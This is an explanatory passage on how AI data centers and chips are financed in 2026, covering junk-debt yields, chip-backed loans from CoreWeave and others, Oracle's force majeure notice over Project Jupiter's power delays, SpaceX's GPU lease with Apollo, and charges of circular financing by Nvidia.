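The difference between 6.125% and 12% overstates how much the price of the same risk changed, because the table covers different types of borrower over the year. Amazon is a safer customer than Anthropic, and a building keeps its value longer than a chip. CoreWeave's July loan is a better comparison for Volta's, since both mainly finance chips. According to 李, CoreWeave had to raise its margin from between 4.25 and 4.5 points to 5.5 while it was selling that loan, so investors were already pushing back on chip loans in July, before junk-bond buyers began insisting on discounts.

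### Yields in trading and rates on new debt

Bloomberg reported on October 29 that at least 18 junk bonds and leveraged loans were yielding 10% or more, and cited interviews with more than 30 financiers. Gestión carried the article in Spanish as *Wall Street empieza a ahogarse en la ola de deuda* (2026), and 金融界 carried it in Chinese.

Most of those 18 borrowers had borrowed earlier at lower rates, so not all of them were paying 10%. Galaxy Digital, for example, pays a 9.875% coupon on $3.51 billion, or about $347 million a year. That interest bill stayed the same when the company's bond traded at a yield of 10.68% in late September, but borrowing the same amount again at that yield would have cost about $28 million more each year.

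The gap between a bond's coupon and its market yield can also favor the borrower. Applied Digital pays 9.25% on its oldest bond, which traded at 104.75 cents on the dollar in late September and yielded only about 7%. Investors would have lent to the nearly finished site it funds at a much lower rate than the company was paying. On floating-rate loans such as Volta's, the borrower's payments rise and fall with the benchmark rate.

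Of the 20 data-center project bonds that Morgan Stanley tracked on September 28, only Zenith Arc's and Galaxy's appear to have yielded more than 10%. Bloomberg's count of 18 a month later isn't directly comparable because it includes loans and probably some companies' general debt, but these differences probably don't explain the whole increase. CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply between the two counts, and several of the 20 projects rely on rent from CoreWeave.

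### Why buyers waited

Financiers had been talking about "indigestion" for almost a year by then. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quoted a warning from JPMorgan strategist Matthew Bailey on November 24, 2025. In 2026 Neil Sutherland, head of US fixed income at the asset manager Schroders, said that indigestion had begun to "show up in tech spreads in particular", CTV News reported. Sutherland was talking about Amazon and Google, and did not doubt that they could repay. The problem was how many bonds they were asking investors to buy. On September 1, Citi still called the strain on the investment-grade market "noticeable, though not critical".

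Investors who expect more debt to be issued have a reason to hold back, even from deals they like. John Yovanovic, co-head of leveraged finance at MetLife Investment Management, told Bloomberg that banks and borrowers had been frank about their willingness to sell new debt at wider spreads, even if that pushed down the price of what investors already owned. A buyer could be right about a deal's long-term return and still see the debt fall below par soon after buying it.

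Suppose an insurer buys a new five-year bond at par with a 9% coupon, and a month later a similar developer has to offer 10%. The insurer's bond falls to about 96.2 cents on the dollar, because buyers won't pay full price for 9% when they can get 10%. That 3.8-cent loss equals about five months' interest. If the insurer had kept its cash in short-term government debt at 4.5% for that month, it would have given up less than 0.4 cents of interest and could then have bought the 10% bond.

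An investor who holds the first bond to maturity still earns 9% if the developer pays. But many funds report the value of their holdings every month or quarter, and their managers have to explain the loss. If enough buyers wait for higher yields, the next developer has to offer them. Buyers find it harder to know when to stop waiting if large bond sales come with little warning, which credit strategists complained about in Baird-Remba's *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (2026). Buyers stop waiting when the yield is high enough to absorb some further losses, as CleanSpark's seems to have been for the investors who placed $10 billion of orders.

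Other firms had doubts about the projects themselves. After visiting the San Francisco Bay Area earlier in the year, the investment firm Diameter Capital Partners began to suspect that technology companies were too optimistic in assuming they could borrow without limit for a $5.5 trillion AI build-out. Its managing partners, Scott Goodwin and Jonathan Lewinsohn, told their investors that some of the business models were unsound. KKR has avoided data centers in remote places because it fears that nobody else will want the buildings when the leases end. Carlyle has turned down several recent deals, citing the need to diversify and be selective. Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bonds at Impax Asset Management, said the firm held less data-center debt than its benchmark because the debts tend to fall in value together and rely on the same kind of collateral.

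Armen Panossian, co-chief executive of the credit investor Oaktree, had become very cautious about the quality of the assets behind data-center deals, citing risks including new technology, construction delays, permits and power supply. Panossian said spreads may have widened in recent weeks because the market was nearly full or because lenders had started to worry about less visible risks.

The two explanations would affect prices differently. If the market is full, costs should rise for every large AI borrower, including the safest, whereas worry about particular risks should mostly raise costs for projects with weak tenants or long construction periods. Both effects are visible, but the second is much larger. Hyperscalers' spreads had widened by about a quarter of a percentage point in 2026, while the spread on a junk bond from the data-center developer Edged, which leases to CoreWeave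 and Alibaba, widened by 1.6 points after the bond was sold. Investors who want higher yields benefit from sounding reluctant, so the prices they paid and the deals they refused are better evidence than their descriptions of the mood.

### When a 12% project stops paying

Higher rates eventually make some projects not worth building. 董 gives the example of a project with a required return of 12%, which has hardly any margin left when debt costs nearly as much. A hypothetical data center costs $1 billion and earns $120 million a year after running costs, a return of 12%. The owner borrows $800 million and invests $200 million. This example excludes taxes and repayments of principal.

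| Interest rate | Yearly interest | Left for the owner | Owner's return on $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $56 million | $64 million | 32% |
| 8.25% | $66 million | $54 million | 27% |
| 10% | $80 million | $40 million | 20% |
| 11% | $88 million | $32 million | 16% |
| 12% | $96 million | $24 million | 12% |
| 13% | $104 million | $16 million | 8% |

At 12%, the project still has $24 million left after paying interest. But the owner now earns the same return as the lenders while taking the first losses, so lending to another data center would be a better investment. In practice an owner would give up on the project before rates reached 12%, because a 16% return may be too little for the risk that construction runs late or over budget.

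Expensive debt also makes mistakes more costly. If income is 10% lower, at $108 million, the owner's return falls from 32% to 26% with a 7% loan, and from 12% to 6% with a 12% loan. If the tenant starts paying a year late, the owner with the 12% loan owes $96 million of interest, almost half of the original investment, with no rent to pay it from.

A discount on the loan raises the cost further, because at 95 cents on the dollar the owner has to borrow $842 million to receive $800 million. At 11%, roughly the starting rate on Volta's loan, interest on the extra $42 million cuts the owner's return from 16% to about 13.7%. The owner also has to repay that $42 million at the end.

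Some borrowers can afford these rates. In 李's article, Goldman's Rich Privorotsky relayed the view of Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, that computing power is still scarce and that AI labs with large revenues can pay enough for it to cover expensive financing. A project that returns 20% can comfortably cover interest of 12%. Minnaar said many companies were racing to bring capacity online and cared less about financing costs. A developer may also accept a high rate during construction if it expects to refinance cheaply once the tenant moves in. That plan has become riskier because yields on the top-rated data-center ABS rose from under 5% to nearly 7% during 2026.

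### After September

New junk-rated deals then almost stopped. On September 23, the developer DDC 01 Propco priced a $1.12 billion bond for a CoreWeave site in Richmond, Virginia. As of early October, weak pricing had reportedly not forced any borrower to abandon a sale in progress. But Volta's loan was the only new AI deal that month in the junk-bond and leveraged-loan markets. On October 16, the day after Volta sold the loan, Mills wrote that Wall Street appeared to be reaching its limit on AI.

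Issuance could have fallen because lenders stopped lending or because borrowers turned down the rates they were offered. Volta's experience suggests that money was available at around 12%, at least for a company with a contract from Anthropic. A developer whose project returns 12% would gain little by borrowing at that rate.

By the end of November, CoreWeave was marketing a $4.3 billion loan tied to its contract with Meta at 3.25 points over a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). That margin was half of Volta's. If the benchmark was still around 4.5%, the interest rate would be about 7.75% before any discount. In March, CoreWeave had paid one point less, 2.25 points over SOFR, on the floating-rate part of an $8.5 billion chip loan that Moody's rated A3, well within investment grade.

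It is hard to tell from the Meta loan whether a developer with a weaker customer could borrow again in early December. The loan's price was also only what Morgan Stanley and MUFG were asking on November 30, and Volta's bankers had to raise their first offer before investors would buy.

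## When a data-center customer can delay, cancel or leave

Bankers could offer CoreWeave's loan at a lower margin than Volta's, probably in part because Meta had promised to pay CoreWeave, while Volta relies on Anthropic. Lenders expect the customer's payments to repay the debt, so they study the customer's contract more closely than the building or the chips.

A building by itself is poor security for a loan, because a new tenant would have to want that much computing space there. Chips are easier to move but lose value within a few years. Suppose the 100-megawatt data center from the earlier example has a $600 million senior loan at 7% and $200 million of riskier debt at 13.5%. Interest comes to $69 million a year. At $125 a month per kilowatt, a tenant pays $150 million a year, more than twice the interest. Without a tenant, the developer has no rent to cover the interest, and lenders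 who seize the building also collect no rent until they find a new tenant.

### Leases and capacity contracts

A tenant with a long lease rents space, power and cooling, and usually installs its own servers. Rent starts when the developer delivers the site in the agreed condition. After that, the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the servers. Under the strictest leases, known as "hell or high water" leases, the tenant has to keep paying even if something goes wrong with the site.

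A capacity contract is a promise of working computers. The customer often has to pay for the chips it has reserved even if it leaves them idle, but only while the neocloud keeps them available. If the chips arrive late or break down too often, the customer can usually pay less, and sometimes it can leave. Contracts vary, but the typical differences are these:

| | Long lease | Capacity contract |
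|---|---|---|
| What the customer pays for | a building with power and cooling | working computing power |
| Who usually owns the chips | the customer | the neocloud |
| When payment starts | when the developer delivers the site | when the chips pass the customer's tests |
| What can reduce payment later | very little, under a strict lease | breakdowns and missed performance targets |
| Length | usually 10 to 15 years | often shorter; six years for Anthropic's contract with Volta |

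Many projects combine a long building lease with a shorter computing contract. For example, a neocloud leases a building for 15 years, fills it with chips and sells the computing to an AI lab for five or six years. If the lab leaves, the neocloud still owes rent. The lenders who financed the building may get their interest for as long as the neocloud has cash, while those who financed the chips have lost the income they were counting on.

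### Who loses when payments stop

When a developer delivers a building late, the customer doesn't start paying rent, but the developer still has to pay interest on its debt. It may recover some of the cost from its builder. Lenders face more risk if the delay lasts long enough for the customer to leave. One hedge fund recently turned down a data-center deal because the counterparty could withdraw after a delay of more than three months, 金融界 reported. A partner at one of the ten largest law firms had seen similar deals in which the computing customer could leave after 180 days or more. These two anecdotes don't show how common such clauses are, but the article names cancellation rights as a main reason raising money became harder.

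A customer is most likely to leave when it can buy computing for less elsewhere, which is also when the developer will struggle to replace it. It has little reason to leave if computing is scarce and prices have risen since it signed. Even a customer that wants to stay can benefit from these exit rights, because it can use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower price.

If a finished building has no electricity, who bears the loss depends on who agreed to supply the power. A developer that promised a building with power hasn't delivered one, so it bears the same costs as if construction had run late. If the tenant agreed to arrange the power, the developer can hand over the building without it and still claim rent.

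Force majeure releases a party from a duty, often temporarily, because of events outside its control, such as a flood or a war. A developer that invokes it may get a later delivery date, which also delays the customer's right to leave. A customer that invokes it may be able to pay later. In both cases the developer still owes interest, because its loan is a separate contract. A party normally has to show that the event prevented it from performing, and higher costs alone usually don't qualify.

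Some contracts allow termination for convenience, which lets the customer leave without giving a reason, usually after a notice period and for a fee. The size of the fee determines who bears the loss. In the 100-megawatt example, a fee of six months' rent would be $75 million, while the debt is $800 million. The developer could lose its whole $200 million investment, and the lenders would need a new tenant to be sure of repayment. If the fee covered all the outstanding debt, the customer would bear most of the loss.

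A customer that pays what it owes and leaves when its contract ends hasn't breached it. Lenders then lose money only if the borrower still has debt it can't repay or refinance. Volta's six-year chip loan is therefore less exposed to this risk than its 16-year lease.

### Oracle's notice in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a 1,400-acre data-center campus under construction in Doña Ana County, in southern New Mexico. Its developer, Stack Infrastructure, belongs to Blue Owl. Oracle will lease the campus and use it to supply computing to OpenAI, as part of the $500 billion Stargate program. Sumitomo Mitsui helped lead $18 billion of loans for the project, according to 董.

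Blue Owl has invested about $3 billion of equity, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Debt therefore makes up about 86% of the combined $21 billion of debt and equity. At the usual debt share of 55% to 65%, banks would have lent about $12 billion to $14 billion. They plausibly lent more because they expected Oracle to pay whatever happened to the site.

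The campus would draw 2.45 gigawatts at full size, far more than most data centers. Oracle plans to generate this power on site with fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn natural gas into electricity, so it needs a gas pipeline and a state air-quality permit. The state twice refused the pipeline's route, according to Stan's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026), and the expected completion date moved from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027. In July, Oracle (2026) urged the state to approve an updated application for the air-quality permit, but a court order then halted the process. New Mexico's Supreme Court lifted the order on September 17, as Salas reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026).

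A week later, on September 24, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the Blue Owl unit a force majeure notice over the power delays. Oracle wanted to delay payments, not leave, if the campus failed to open in 2028 as planned, according to KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*, which carried Reuters' summary. Reuters' source said Oracle pays a lower rent while the site is under development and a higher one after completion, and the notice would extend the period of lower rent. Blue Owl would still collect the higher rent for as many years as planned, but starting later.

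The source also said Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during development and about 11% after completion. On $3 billion, that is $270 million a year at first and $330 million later. If this accounts for the whole difference in rent, a six-month delay would postpone only about $30 million of income. Six months' interest on the loans would be much larger, at $630 million if Oracle's developer had drawn all $18 billion at an assumed rate of 7%. The source said Oracle is responsible for the debt costs. The notice could be worth more to Oracle if principal repayments also start when the higher rent does.

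Oracle said that the project was still on schedule and that such notices "are commonplace in developments of this scale", according to Sunil's *Oracle invokes ‘force majeure’ to shield itself from data center issues* (2026). It added that companies often use them to preserve their rights and that a notice doesn't by itself mean a delay. This is plausible, because many contracts require a party to give notice soon after it learns of a problem, and Oracle could lose the right to claim relief in 2028 if it waited. A pipeline that opens in February 2027 would also leave time before the project's planned opening. Oracle's shares still fell about 4% that day.

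It isn't clear that Oracle's claim would succeed. In its favor, the state's refusals and the court order were outside Oracle's control. But Reuters' source said the contract makes Oracle responsible for securing power, so Blue Owl could argue that Oracle had accepted this risk. In October Oracle was also considering truck deliveries of gas, which it already used at a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). If trucks could supply enough gas, the missing pipeline would make power more expensive rather than impossible to obtain. Bloomberg's report left open whether the notice would free Oracle from any financial obligations.

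### Why people close to the loan were less worried

People familiar with the $18 billion loan told The Information that it was well structured for lenders, according to 董. They said Oracle couldn't use the notice to escape its lease payments even if the site never got power. Reuters' source went further and said Oracle couldn't terminate the lease under any circumstances. The accounts agree, but both come from unnamed people, some of whom may benefit if others trust the loan.

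If they are right, the notice barely changes what lenders receive. Oracle bears most of the cost of a delay, because it would have to pay for a campus that brought in no money from OpenAI. Its free cash flow was already −$5 billion in its latest quarter. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader said investors worried that Oracle would have to wait longer for some of its contracted revenue, according to Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026). The brokerage William Blair expected little short-term effect because Project Jupiter wasn't due to contribute revenue in fiscal 2027.

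A strict lease also leaves lenders dependent on Oracle's ability to pay. That may be why the project's debt already traded at stressed prices before the notice became public, even though the lease looked safe. Many other projects have weaker tenants and contracts that are easier to leave, and the notice was a reminder to their lenders that a large customer will use whatever rights it has.

### Project Jupiter since the notice

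The permit became the larger obstacle in October. Emails published by the Santa Fe New Mexican showed that independent modeling had estimated more pollution than the developers predicted, according to Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). Oracle then said it would try to cut the site's emissions by more than 30%. Meanwhile, state lawyers were challenging the federal environmental review of the pipeline.

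Trucked gas can't solve the permit problem, because the fuel cells need the permit wherever the gas comes from. By October 19 the developers hadn't started building the power plant, as Gentin reported in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). The state had planned to decide on the permit in November. At the end of October, neither its environment department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether that timetable was realistic, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

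On November 5, Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the developers had joined the state in asking for a later public hearing. The developers had not previously sought to delay the permit. The buildings already standing had no power. The campus could still open in 2028, but the developers have less time to build its power plant.

### A six-month delay and a 180-day exit

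Project Jupiter's lenders may not have to worry about an exit clause, but another project could lose its customer over a similar delay. In the hypothetical timeline below, the developer of the 100-megawatt data center has promised to deliver a site with power on March 1, 2027. The power arrives six months late, and tests take another month. The developer has drawn all $800 million of its debt, and the contract gives it no extra time for power delays.

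| Date in 2027 | Days late | What happens | Interest since March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0 | The building is finished but has no power, so rent doesn't start | $0 |
| June 1 | 92 | A customer with a three-month exit could soon leave, or already can | $17 million |
| August 28 | 180 | A customer with a 180-day exit can leave | $34 million |
| September 1 | 184 | Power arrives | $35 million |
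| October 1 | 214 | Tests end and the site is ready | $40 million |

The customer can leave on August 28, four days before the power arrives and more than a month before the site is ready. If it stays, the developer starts collecting $12.5 million a month in October. In the meantime, the developer has paid $40 million in interest, equal to a fifth of its original investment. If the customer leaves and the developer needs a year to replace it, the interest bill reaches $103 million before the developer collects any rent.

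Whether a customer can leave over a delay can depend on small differences in the dates. Project Jupiter's pipeline slipped by 170 days. If a data center were delivered that late, the customer could leave under a contract that allowed exit after a three-month delay, but the delay would be ten days too short under one that required 180 days.

### What protections lenders ask for

Oracle's notice led lenders to examine contract terms and loan conditions more closely, 董 reported. One banker expected some banks to demand stricter protections or reassess the risk of their loans, but there is less evidence of what banks have obtained since.

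Project lenders have several standard ways to protect themselves. They can refuse to release money until the developer has its permits and a firm supply of power. They can insist that a customer wait a year before leaving, which would stop the customer from leaving in the timeline above. They can also ask for a direct agreement that requires the customer to warn them before leaving and give them time to fix the problem. A guarantee from a stronger company, like Google's promise to cover Fluidstack's rent, helps if the customer runs out of money, but lenders need to check that it still applies if the site is late.

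Another common protection is an interest reserve, money that the developer sets aside at the start to pay interest during a delay. Covering the full 214 days in the example would take about $40 million. If the developer borrowed that money too, its debt would rise by 5%.

CleanSpark agreed to repay principal early, which reduces what lenders can lose if Meta leaves or doesn't renew. This helps little if the building is late, because the developer has no rent with which to make the repayments. If Anthropic left, the concessions that Volta's lenders won would not replace its payments.

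A banker told The Information that investors who once accepted long construction periods and inexperienced developers for a high yield may now be able to earn a similar return on safer debt. New developers may therefore need better contract terms to borrow at all.

Lenders had pressed for better terms well before Oracle's notice. In December 2025, Blue Owl left talks to finance a one-gigawatt Oracle data center in Michigan, a deal worth up to $10 billion. Newser reported that lenders had demanded tougher lease and debt terms, which made the project less attractive to Blue Owl than earlier projects. Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025) reported that Blue Owl was also concerned about possible delays. Oracle said its talks over the site were on schedule and did not involve Blue Owl.

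## How money passes from lenders through neoclouds to Nvidia

The rapid fall in chips' value is a bigger problem for neoclouds and their lenders than for Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, because Nvidia receives its money around the time of delivery, while the lenders may wait six years to be repaid. But Nvidia also invests in its customers, guarantees leases for one of them and rents computing power from cloud companies, so some of the money it spends can come back as sales.

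### From the lender to Nvidia and back

Suppose a neocloud has a contract to rent computing power to an AI lab. It sets up an SPV to own the chips, and a bank or fund agrees to lend the SPV most of the purchase price. The neocloud puts in the rest. The money usually moves in this order:

1. As each batch of servers becomes ready, the SPV draws part of the loan and pays Nvidia, or a server builder that buys from Nvidia.
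2. The SPV installs the servers in a data center, and the lab starts paying once they pass its tests.
3. The lab's payments go into an account that the lenders oversee. Electricity, rent and other running costs come out first, because the chips earn nothing without them. Interest and principal come next.
4. The neocloud receives what is left.

If the lab stops paying, the lenders can take the SPV's chips and its rights under the contract. The neocloud's other creditors have no claim on either until those lenders are repaid. Chips are awkward security, though, because a lender that seizes them also needs space and electricity to run them. The newsletter writer Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that after a default, the grid connection would be worth more than the servers.

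Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for its quarter ending in October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion. The other $47.5 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier, came from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Loans to neoclouds pay for part of that $47.5 billion. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs.

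### The terms of one chip-backed loan

On March 30, 2026, a CoreWeave SPV signed an $8.5 billion loan agreement, which CoreWeave (2026) summarized in a filing with the US securities regulator. The SPV can draw the money in stages until June 2027, and pays 0.5% a year on whatever it hasn't drawn. The last repayment is due on March 31, 2032. The floating-rate part costs 2.25 percentage points over SOFR. The fixed rate is based on a weighted average life of 3.14 years, which is the average time a dollar of principal is outstanding. That is about half of the loan's six-year term, so the SPV has to repay much of the loan well before 2032.

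Almost everything the SPV owns secures the debt. CoreWeave also pledged its ownership of the SPV, so lenders could take over the SPV itself instead of seizing its servers one by one. CoreWeave's guarantee covers only specified "bad acts", which in loans like this usually means fraud or misuse of the money. If the customer stopped paying, the lenders couldn't demand the shortfall from CoreWeave.

The lenders rely on the customer instead. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the loan is backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the amount borrowed. Certain problems with important contracts count as a default, so lenders may be able to act before the SPV misses a payment. From July 2027 at the latest, the SPV must also have at least $1.15 of income available for every dollar of interest and principal due,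 a debt-service coverage ratio of 1.15.

Lenders demanded stricter terms when customer contracts were weaker. The $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave closed in August lasts about five years, but customer contracts average only about three years, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). CoreWeave had to pay 5.5 percentage points over SOFR, fully guarantee the debt and accept a minimum coverage ratio of 1.35. That guarantee protects lenders less than it appears to, because a slump in demand for computing would hurt the parent and the SPV at the same time.

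In May, CoreWeave paid 4.5 points on a $3.1 billion loan of about five and a half years. In early December, it priced the $4.3 billion loan tied to its Meta contract at 3 points over SOFR, a quarter of a point less than the banks were asking on November 30. All four loans finance similar equipment, so the differences in cost probably reflect the customers and their contracts, as they do for data-center bonds.

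### When rents fall 30% a year

An index from the research firm SemiAnalysis tracks short-term rents for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Feeley puts the drop in those rents at about 57% from the second half of 2023 to October 2025, or roughly a third a year.

In a hypothetical example, a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $700 million of the cost at 10%. It repays $140 million of principal a year for five years. The chips bring in $450 million after running costs in the first year. That income then falls 30% a year, and so does the chips' resale price.

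| Year | Income ($ million) | Interest and principal due ($ million) | Coverage ratio | Debt at year-end ($ million) | Resale value at year-end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 210 | 2.14 | 560 | 700 |
| 2 | 315 | 196 | 1.61 | 420 | 490 |
| 3 | 221 | 182 | 1.21 | 280 | 343 |
| 4 | 154 | 168 | 0.92 | 140 | 240 |
| 5 | 108 | 154 | 0.70 | 0 | 168 |

In year four the chips no longer earn enough to cover the payments. Over all five years they bring in about $1.25 billion and lenders are due $910 million, so the neocloud can still repay if it saves about $60 million of its early surplus. A fast-growing neocloud may already have spent that surplus on more chips. In practice the shortfall would also come sooner, because electricity doesn't get cheaper when rents fall.

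A fixed-price contract for the full five years would solve the problem. At $250 million a year, the neocloud would earn about the same total, and the coverage ratio would start at 1.19 and rise every year. If the customer instead paid $330 million a year for three years and then left, the ratio would reach 1.8 in the third year and fall to 0.9 in the fourth. A test based on past income would not reveal the fall in advance. CoreWeave's August lenders took this kind of risk by lending for five years against three-year contracts.

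The chips in the example are always worth more than the remaining debt, but only by $70 million after two years, and a forced sale could easily cost the lenders more than that. Feeley gives a bleaker example of a loan of the same size, with $700 million still owed after two years on chips worth $430 million. But that leaves out repayments, which would reduce the debt to $420 million by then if made in equal amounts over five years. Lenders would also be less protected if they financed more of the cost. If they had lent $850 million in the original example, the neocloud would owe $510 million after two years on chips worth $490 million.

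Neoclouds' accounts usually show a slower decline. Companies depreciate equipment by spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, and another neocloud, Nebius, moved from four years to five in January 2026. Chips that cost $1 billion and were depreciated in equal amounts over six years would still be on the books at $500 million after three years, compared with a resale value of $343 million in the example. A longer assumed life raises reported profit in the early years but brings in no extra cash to repay lenders.

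### Whether older chips keep their value

The H100 figures end in October 2025, and rents may have followed a different trend since. Feeley wrote in late October 2026 that there was still no sustained recovery, but other evidence is more favorable to older chips.

In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that cloud providers' GPUs had sold out, including earlier generations, according to Longport. Nvidia benefits if customers believe that its chips last, so lenders' decisions are better evidence. CoreWeave (2026) described its August loan as "reflecting lender confidence in long-term GPU demand". The lenders accepted about two years without guaranteed customers, but they also pushed up the margin, and the banks reportedly offered them a discount of as much as 3 cents on the dollar.

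Large customers were also paying high rents in 2026. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and weeks later about 110,000 to Google for $920 million a month (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic's rent works out to about $5.30 per chip per hour, and Google's to about $11.50. The two deals may cover different chips and services, so they are weak evidence of what an old H100 is worth.

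Older chips can stay profitable as long as computing is scarce, but the scarcity may not last for the full term of a five-year loan. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest results, which suggests that many more new chips are on the way.

### SpaceX's debt for chips

SpaceX, which announced its acquisition of Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, has arranged what it calls the largest chip financing so far. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) describes a plan in which an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo would buy Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and lease them to SpaceX in batches. SpaceX expected to repay about $40 billion of principal over roughly five years.

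Musk said in late October that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt, most of it callable, meaning that the borrower can repay it early (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*). At that point SpaceX had a binding commitment but no signed lease. On November 20, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to pay for the chips, after strong demand allowed them to increase the size (Reuters, 2026, *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*). The notes include senior debt and subordinated debt, which is repaid after the senior debt.

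SpaceX signed the lease on December 1 for up to $51.3 billion of equipment. SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch before the Apollo entity buys it, or up to about $7.7 billion in all. It repays the remaining $43.6 billion in 19 quarterly installments at about 8.28% interest (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*). SpaceX can then buy the chips for a nominal sum, so the lease works much like a loan. The notes and upfront payments add up to roughly the full price, which suggests that the Apollo entity puts in little other money.

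The upfront payment gives lenders considerably more protection than the October terms, which called for 20 equal installments and no upfront payment, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). If chips lose 30% of their value a year, a batch is worth 49% of its cost after two years. At that point, SpaceX would owe about 49% of the cost under the signed lease, compared with 60% under the October terms.

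That may still not be enough in a forced sale. *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rating agency KBRA noted uncertainty about what the chips would fetch. Lenders therefore depend mainly on SpaceX, which reportedly has to pay rent whatever the equipment's condition. If SpaceX ends a lease early, it owes the outstanding balance plus a make-whole payment to compensate the lenders, so the right to repay early is worth less than Musk's description might suggest.

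Musk argued that SpaceX could borrow because its satellite internet service, Starlink, brings in money that doesn't depend on AI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*). SpaceX's businesses outside its AI segment brought in about $7 billion in the September quarter, while the lease will cost about $3.2 billion a quarter at first, once all the chips are running. But the $7 billion is revenue, and SpaceX also has to pay for rockets and satellites out of it.

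The lease's interest rate is about 2.4 percentage points higher than the average coupon on SpaceX's senior bonds, which adds roughly $1 billion of interest in the first full year. SpaceX may have accepted the higher rate because it doubted it could sell another $44 billion of its own bonds at close to the old rate.

### Nvidia as investor, customer, guarantor and matchmaker

Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). An investment can lead to much larger chip sales. If a neocloud must pay 30% of the cost of its chips and can borrow the rest, $100 million from Nvidia can support purchases of $333 million. Lambda, a neocloud that Nvidia has backed, borrowed $926 million in 2026 to buy GPUs (debtserious, *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*).

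Nvidia also rents computing power from cloud companies. Its results for the October 2025 quarter, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, list $26 billion of multi-year cloud agreements, up from $12.6 billion three months earlier. Nvidia said it needed them for research and its own cloud service. For a neocloud with spare capacity, a contract like this makes up for a lack of other customers and gives lenders a creditworthy company whose payments they can rely on.

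Nvidia's largest known promise is to back OpenAI's leases in Ohio with guarantees of up to $105 billion, according to an August 2026 filing cited by Feeley. The guarantees cover land, power and the shell of the buildings. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI fails to meet its obligations, but the maximum is almost as much as Nvidia's data-center revenue for one quarter. Other chip companies make similar promises. Broadcom, for example, backed a $36 billion deal in summer 2026 that finances chips for Anthropic.

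On August 10, Nvidia (2026) announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Customers could then use computing equipment as collateral for new debt. Gillespie (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had approached only those six firms and that none had refused.

*NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the agreements are non-binding. The $500 billion is best read as a target. IT Brief UK notes that it is neither Nvidia revenue nor a single fund. Apollo, Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and KKR all took part in SpaceX's deal, which shows that the firms can raise large sums for chips. But the deal equals less than a tenth of the target and depends on an unusually strong tenant.

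### The charge of circular financing

Critics say Nvidia gives customers money, they spend it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sales as revenue. If so, Nvidia's sales overstate how much others are willing to pay for AI computing.

Suppliers often help customers pay, and that alone doesn't make a sale circular. A tractor maker may lend a farmer the price of a tractor, and the farmer repays the loan from crop sales. The arrangement would be circular if the farmer could repay only with more money from the tractor maker.

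The hypothetical figures below show what happens when Nvidia invests $100 million in a neocloud that spends everything it raises on Nvidia's chips. In this example, producing the chips costs Nvidia 25% of their price, which is close to the actual share.

| | Nvidia is the only source of money | Outside lenders add $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | $100 million | $400 million |
| Nvidia's production costs | $25 million | $100 million |
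| Nvidia's gross profit | $75 million | $300 million |
| Change in Nvidia's cash, after its investment | −$25 million | +$200 million |

Without outside lenders, Nvidia reports a gross profit of $75 million even though its cash has fallen by $25 million. It also owns shares in the neocloud that may not be worth $100 million. With outside lenders, most of the revenue is money Nvidia did not supply itself. If the neocloud then fails and its shares become worthless, Nvidia is still $200 million ahead, while the lenders have to recover what they can from used chips.

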